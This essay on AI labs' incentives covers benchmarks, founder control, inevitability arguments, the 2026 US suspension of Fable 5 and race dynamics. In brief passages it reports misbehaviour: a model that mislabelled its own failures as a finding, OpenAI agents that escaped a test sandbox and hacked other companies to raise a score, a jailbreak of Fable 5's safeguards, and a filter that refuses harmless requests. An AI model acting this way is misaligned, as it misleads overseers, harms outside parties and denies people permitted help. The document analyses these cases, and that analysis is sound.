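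*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an outside check in which Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, using the standards it applies to employees. The leading models met about 65 per cent of the requirements in October. They did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its test runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

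*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November and that none met its standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore failed to show a large difference that would matter to an employer.

This pattern partly supports Reed, since the models are strongest where laboratories have concentrated. But code is also easy to check automatically, so a laboratory run entirely by curious scientists might have started with it too. These systems are also far more general than a chess program or an expert system. Ethan Mollick tested Fable 5.2 on jobs ranging from hacking a keyboard to planning a business, and calls it "jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. The market seems to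 have rewarded systems that can attempt almost anything, while making them best at work that sells and is easy to check.

### Famous problems as advertising

Laboratories also work on problems that no customer has asked them to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near the top that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and helped to solve long-standing open problems. Before listing prices, Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 mentions two solved problems in black hole physics and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

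Solutions to open mathematical problems make good advertising because they are hard to fake. A buyer can't easily tell whether a model's legal advice is sound, and a high benchmark score may mean only that the questions were in the model's training data. But a model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, and a computer can check every step of a proof, so even someone who knows no mathematics can trust the result.

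A high mathematics score is narrower evidence of a model's ability than many buyers may assume. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model leads on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beats it in software engineering by 167 points to 164, so a firm that chose a programming assistant by its mathematics score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

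In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that using famous ones as a benchmark harms the subject. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and solving the problem is only a proxy for that. A company gets publicity as soon as a proof is confirmed, even if nobody learns much from it.

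This work is compatible with Anthropic's commercial interests. Hindustan Times presented Fable 5.2 as giving the company momentum for its initial public offering, which took place ten days after the launch. The researchers may care only about the mathematics, but their employer benefits either way, so a project like this can't show which motive matters more.

### Can a mission overrule the shareholders?

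Founders cite aims beyond profit. OpenAI's founders set up a non-profit before turning to investors. Anthropic's founders protected their aims with voting rules, which the company set out when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Fortune described these rules in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

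Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and can do so without losing control of the company. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders get a claim on the profits but almost no say in how Anthropic earns them.

People bought the shares anyway. Some may value the mission, and others may expect the founders to make money. Dutta and Radner's model suggests that founder control may help a company survive, because shareholders without votes can't demand its cash reserves.

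A mission works against the market only when it makes a company give up money it could have earned. Otherwise, a founder who wants to build powerful AI for humanity's benefit will do many of the same things as one who wants to get rich, such as hiring the best researchers, buying chips and selling access to the models. The voting rules give Anthropic's founders the power to put the mission ahead of profit, but they don't show that the founders will do so.

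The founders also have less freedom than their votes alone would give them. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly a year's revenue within twelve months, and many of its contracts can't be cancelled. The founders can turn down a product or delay a model without asking shareholders. But if they slowed the whole company down, it would still owe the money, and would need customers or investors to provide it once the cash ran out.

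## Cases of restraint: can competition be overruled?

A company that owes its suppliers a year's revenue can't easily slow down. The founders of Mechanize, the start-up that aims to automate all work, go much further. They argue that nobody can prevent AI from taking over virtually every job, whatever companies and governments decide. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. The argument has four premises:

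1. Inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.
2. Separate societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, they had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, as Spain did.
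3. Bans fail when a technology offers a large advantage and has no substitute. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. None of them succeeded for long.
4. Full automation has no substitute. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

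The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago asks why a company would need to recruit people for something inevitable. He compares the company's founders to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. The advertisement is a reason to read the essay warily but doesn't refute its argument, since people can think something is inevitable and still want it sooner. Drago also has a commercial interest, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful.

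### What double inventions prove

AI's history gives the first premise some support. Several people invented backpropagation separately, and deep learning took off within a few years after researchers began using gaming chips. Barnett and colleagues add that enough compute for GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it two years later.

But a double invention shows only that something was possible and that more than one person was looking for it. It is not evidence about the inventions that nobody made. Suppose inventors work independently and would find each possible invention 1.26 times on average within a generation. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for chance events of this kind, they would make 36 per cent of the possible inventions more than once, 36 per cent exactly once and 28 per cent not at all. Half of all recorded inventions would then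 have been made more than once, even though inventors had missed more than a quarter of the possible ones.

The more inventors there are, the smaller the share of advances that nobody makes. If AI laboratories would make a given advance five times over on average, the chance that none of them makes it is 0.7 per cent. If one laboratory drops out and the average falls to four, the chance is still only 1.8 per cent. The best argument for the Mechanize view is therefore that one company's refusal hardly matters. However, the calculation assumes that the laboratories decide independently, and a law, a treaty or a shortage of chips can affect all of them at once.

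The second premise is weaker. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed separately, but Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and not on carts. The Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, though people could have pushed the carts themselves. Whatever the reason, the example doesn't fit the claim of "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". Wheeled vehicles came to Mexico from Europe, so the cars in Mexico City today show an invention spreading rather than two societies converging.

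### Exceptions that change the rule

Two technologies seem to contradict the third premise. Several countries have given up or restricted nuclear power, and nobody has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas. They accept cloning as a counterexample but say that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

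Both replies are reasonable, but each adds a condition. The essay starts by claiming that inventions follow almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. By the end, the claim covers only technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and can't be replaced by anything else. Drago calls the result unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, one can say it wasn't decisive. That is slightly unfair, since someone could list the decisive technologies in advance and see whether people build them. But Barnett and colleagues chose their conditions after seeing which technologies people had given up, so those cases can't also count as evidence for the rule.

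The essay treats nuclear weapons as a better test of humanity's restraint, because they offer a power that nothing else does. Nine countries have them and show little sign of giving them up, which supports the essay's argument. But Germany and Japan could build them and haven't, partly because the United States protects both. If an ally's protection counts as a substitute for nuclear weapons, it is hard to name a technology that has no substitute.

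The list of failed bans has a similar problem, because it leaves out bans that worked. China, for example, kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, although foreigners would have profited enormously from learning it.

### Is a person with better tools a substitute?

The essay's rule implies that people could restrain full automation if workers using AI were nearly as good and as cheap as full automation. Drago thinks they might be, and compares them to renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more, and it became competitive. Drago hopes that tools for individual workers will improve in the same way, because they have more customers than full automation and so give their makers faster feedback.

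The comparison fails because of wages. Suppose a person paid £20 an hour takes an hour to do a job, and an AI tool that costs 10p per job cuts this to fifteen minutes. The job now costs £5.10, of which £5 is wages. If an autonomous system does it for £3, the person can't match that price even with a free tool. They have to get faster or do work that is worth at least £2.10 more. Preventing one extra mistake in every 950 jobs would be enough if a mistake costs £2,000, but if it costs £20, they would have to prevent more than one in every ten jobs.

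People with tools therefore seem to be a good substitute in some jobs and a poor one in others. They will probably be a good substitute in fewer jobs as machines make fewer mistakes, but the claim that this will extend to "virtually all" jobs is a forecast, and the essay supports it mostly with the example of cleaning a room.

### Technologies that people turned down

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them in detail.

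| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Protests, referendums and safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

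These sums are large, but it isn't clear who would have received them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason for doubt. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the company that builds the plant can't charge them for it. This is the problem of appropriability again, and it makes these cases less like AI, whose makers can charge for each use.

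Economic incentives don't explain everything. AI Impacts puts the cost of geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year. A country that received only a tenth of the benefit would gain at least $100 billion, yet no country has done it. Governments say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but researchers can't show that without experiments, and opponents have stopped the experiments.

Taboos against research work best when a field is small. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI is now far too large a field for a few prestigious scientists to keep people away from it.

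Limiting how much of a technology gets built may also slow its progress, as happened with nuclear power. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then public opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less, and safety rules eventually made American plants about ten times as expensive. A ban on selling AI models would have less effect on what engineers learn, because a laboratory can go on improving a model without selling it. But the ban would still cut off the money for that work. Customers cover most of Anthropic's costs, and investors would be unlikely to fund OpenAI's research for long if it could never sell the results.

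Rules on AI would also be harder to enforce. A nuclear plant under construction is easy to see, but a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. If a single system could endanger the whole world, regulators would have to stop every such system.

### How long does a ban have to last?

Ethics boards delayed COVID-19 vaccines, perhaps by more than a month. Germany's decision to shut its nuclear plants changed the direction of technology, because Germans still needed electricity and got it from other sources. The restraint on human cloning comes closest to outright prevention, but it may turn out to be a long delay.

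Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, but deny that they can forgo it altogether. Over a long enough period, their claim is plausible. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting two hundred. The technology is then practically inevitable, but a ban could still delay it for decades. Because the claim doesn't include a date, it is compatible with almost any policy.

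*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Its example is the British Empire, which was always going to end. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

Timing also matters a good deal if Barnett's own estimate is right. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within twenty years at about one in three. Mechanize's founders expect people to live on investments, welfare and charity rather than wages. Setting those up properly takes time, which a delay would provide. But a delay would harm people who need medical cures, if Barnett and colleagues are right that automation will bring them. Whether to slow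 down is therefore a real choice with harms on both sides, and the inevitability argument can't settle it.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American government overruled one of the world's leading AI companies. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order received at 5.21pm barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

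Investors valued the company at more than $900 billion at the time. An executive order that same month had declared that the United States was not creating a licensing system for AI (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

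This is clear evidence that a government can override commercial incentives, at least briefly and at home, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on principle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The order also concerned access to two finished models, not the training of new ones.

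Competitors abroad didn't hold back. The Beijing company Zhipu announced its most advanced model soon afterwards and let anyone download it, so nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. Thorbecke, in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, notes that Zhipu set the launch for 5.21, apparently to mock the time of the order, and that its shares surged.

The number of customers who switched because of the order is harder to estimate. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. Most of those months came before the order, and Chinese models were also much cheaper.

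The government has kept its power since the episode ended. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman complained about "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In August, officials reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for new models but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

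### Can rivals hold back together?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask for a pause. According to The Decoder, their statement says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

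Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down, and these invented numbers show how good each result is for the first lab.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A penalty for racing makes holding back the better choice if it takes away more than one point on average. The penalty must therefore exceed two points if inspectors catch half of those who race, and ten points if they catch a tenth.

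The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the Mechanize essay on related grounds. Humanity coordinates badly now, but this could change, and some people are working on technology to help. But a civilisation may need generations to learn to act together, and the laboratories are talking about years.

Companies sometimes hold back on their own. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models as a result. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests, and Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some customers balked at them. Both companies gave something up, but neither stopped competing, and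 OpenAI had good commercial reasons to pause and fix a product that had just broken into other companies' computers.

The laboratories have also asked for limits that would bind all of them. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has also called for an international watchdog, but Gizmodo reported that building an automated AI researcher is one of the company's main goals. The game predicts this behaviour, since a laboratory can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still race until they do.

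Any agreement would need a limit that inspectors can measure. A cap on training compute is an obvious candidate, but Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth of the previous year's level each year. A laboratory could therefore respect a fixed cap and keep racing, which is like having inspectors who catch almost nobody in the game above.

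The July statement shows that senior people at competing companies can publicly ask for the same thing. It is too early to tell whether they would keep to an agreement that cost them money, because the tools for coordinating such an agreement didn't exist when they signed the statement. An agreement between American companies also wouldn't bind Zhipu or DeepSeek.

Overruling competition would require governments to act. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if both countries keep to this agreement, it restricts only how their militaries use AI and does not limit what laboratories can train.
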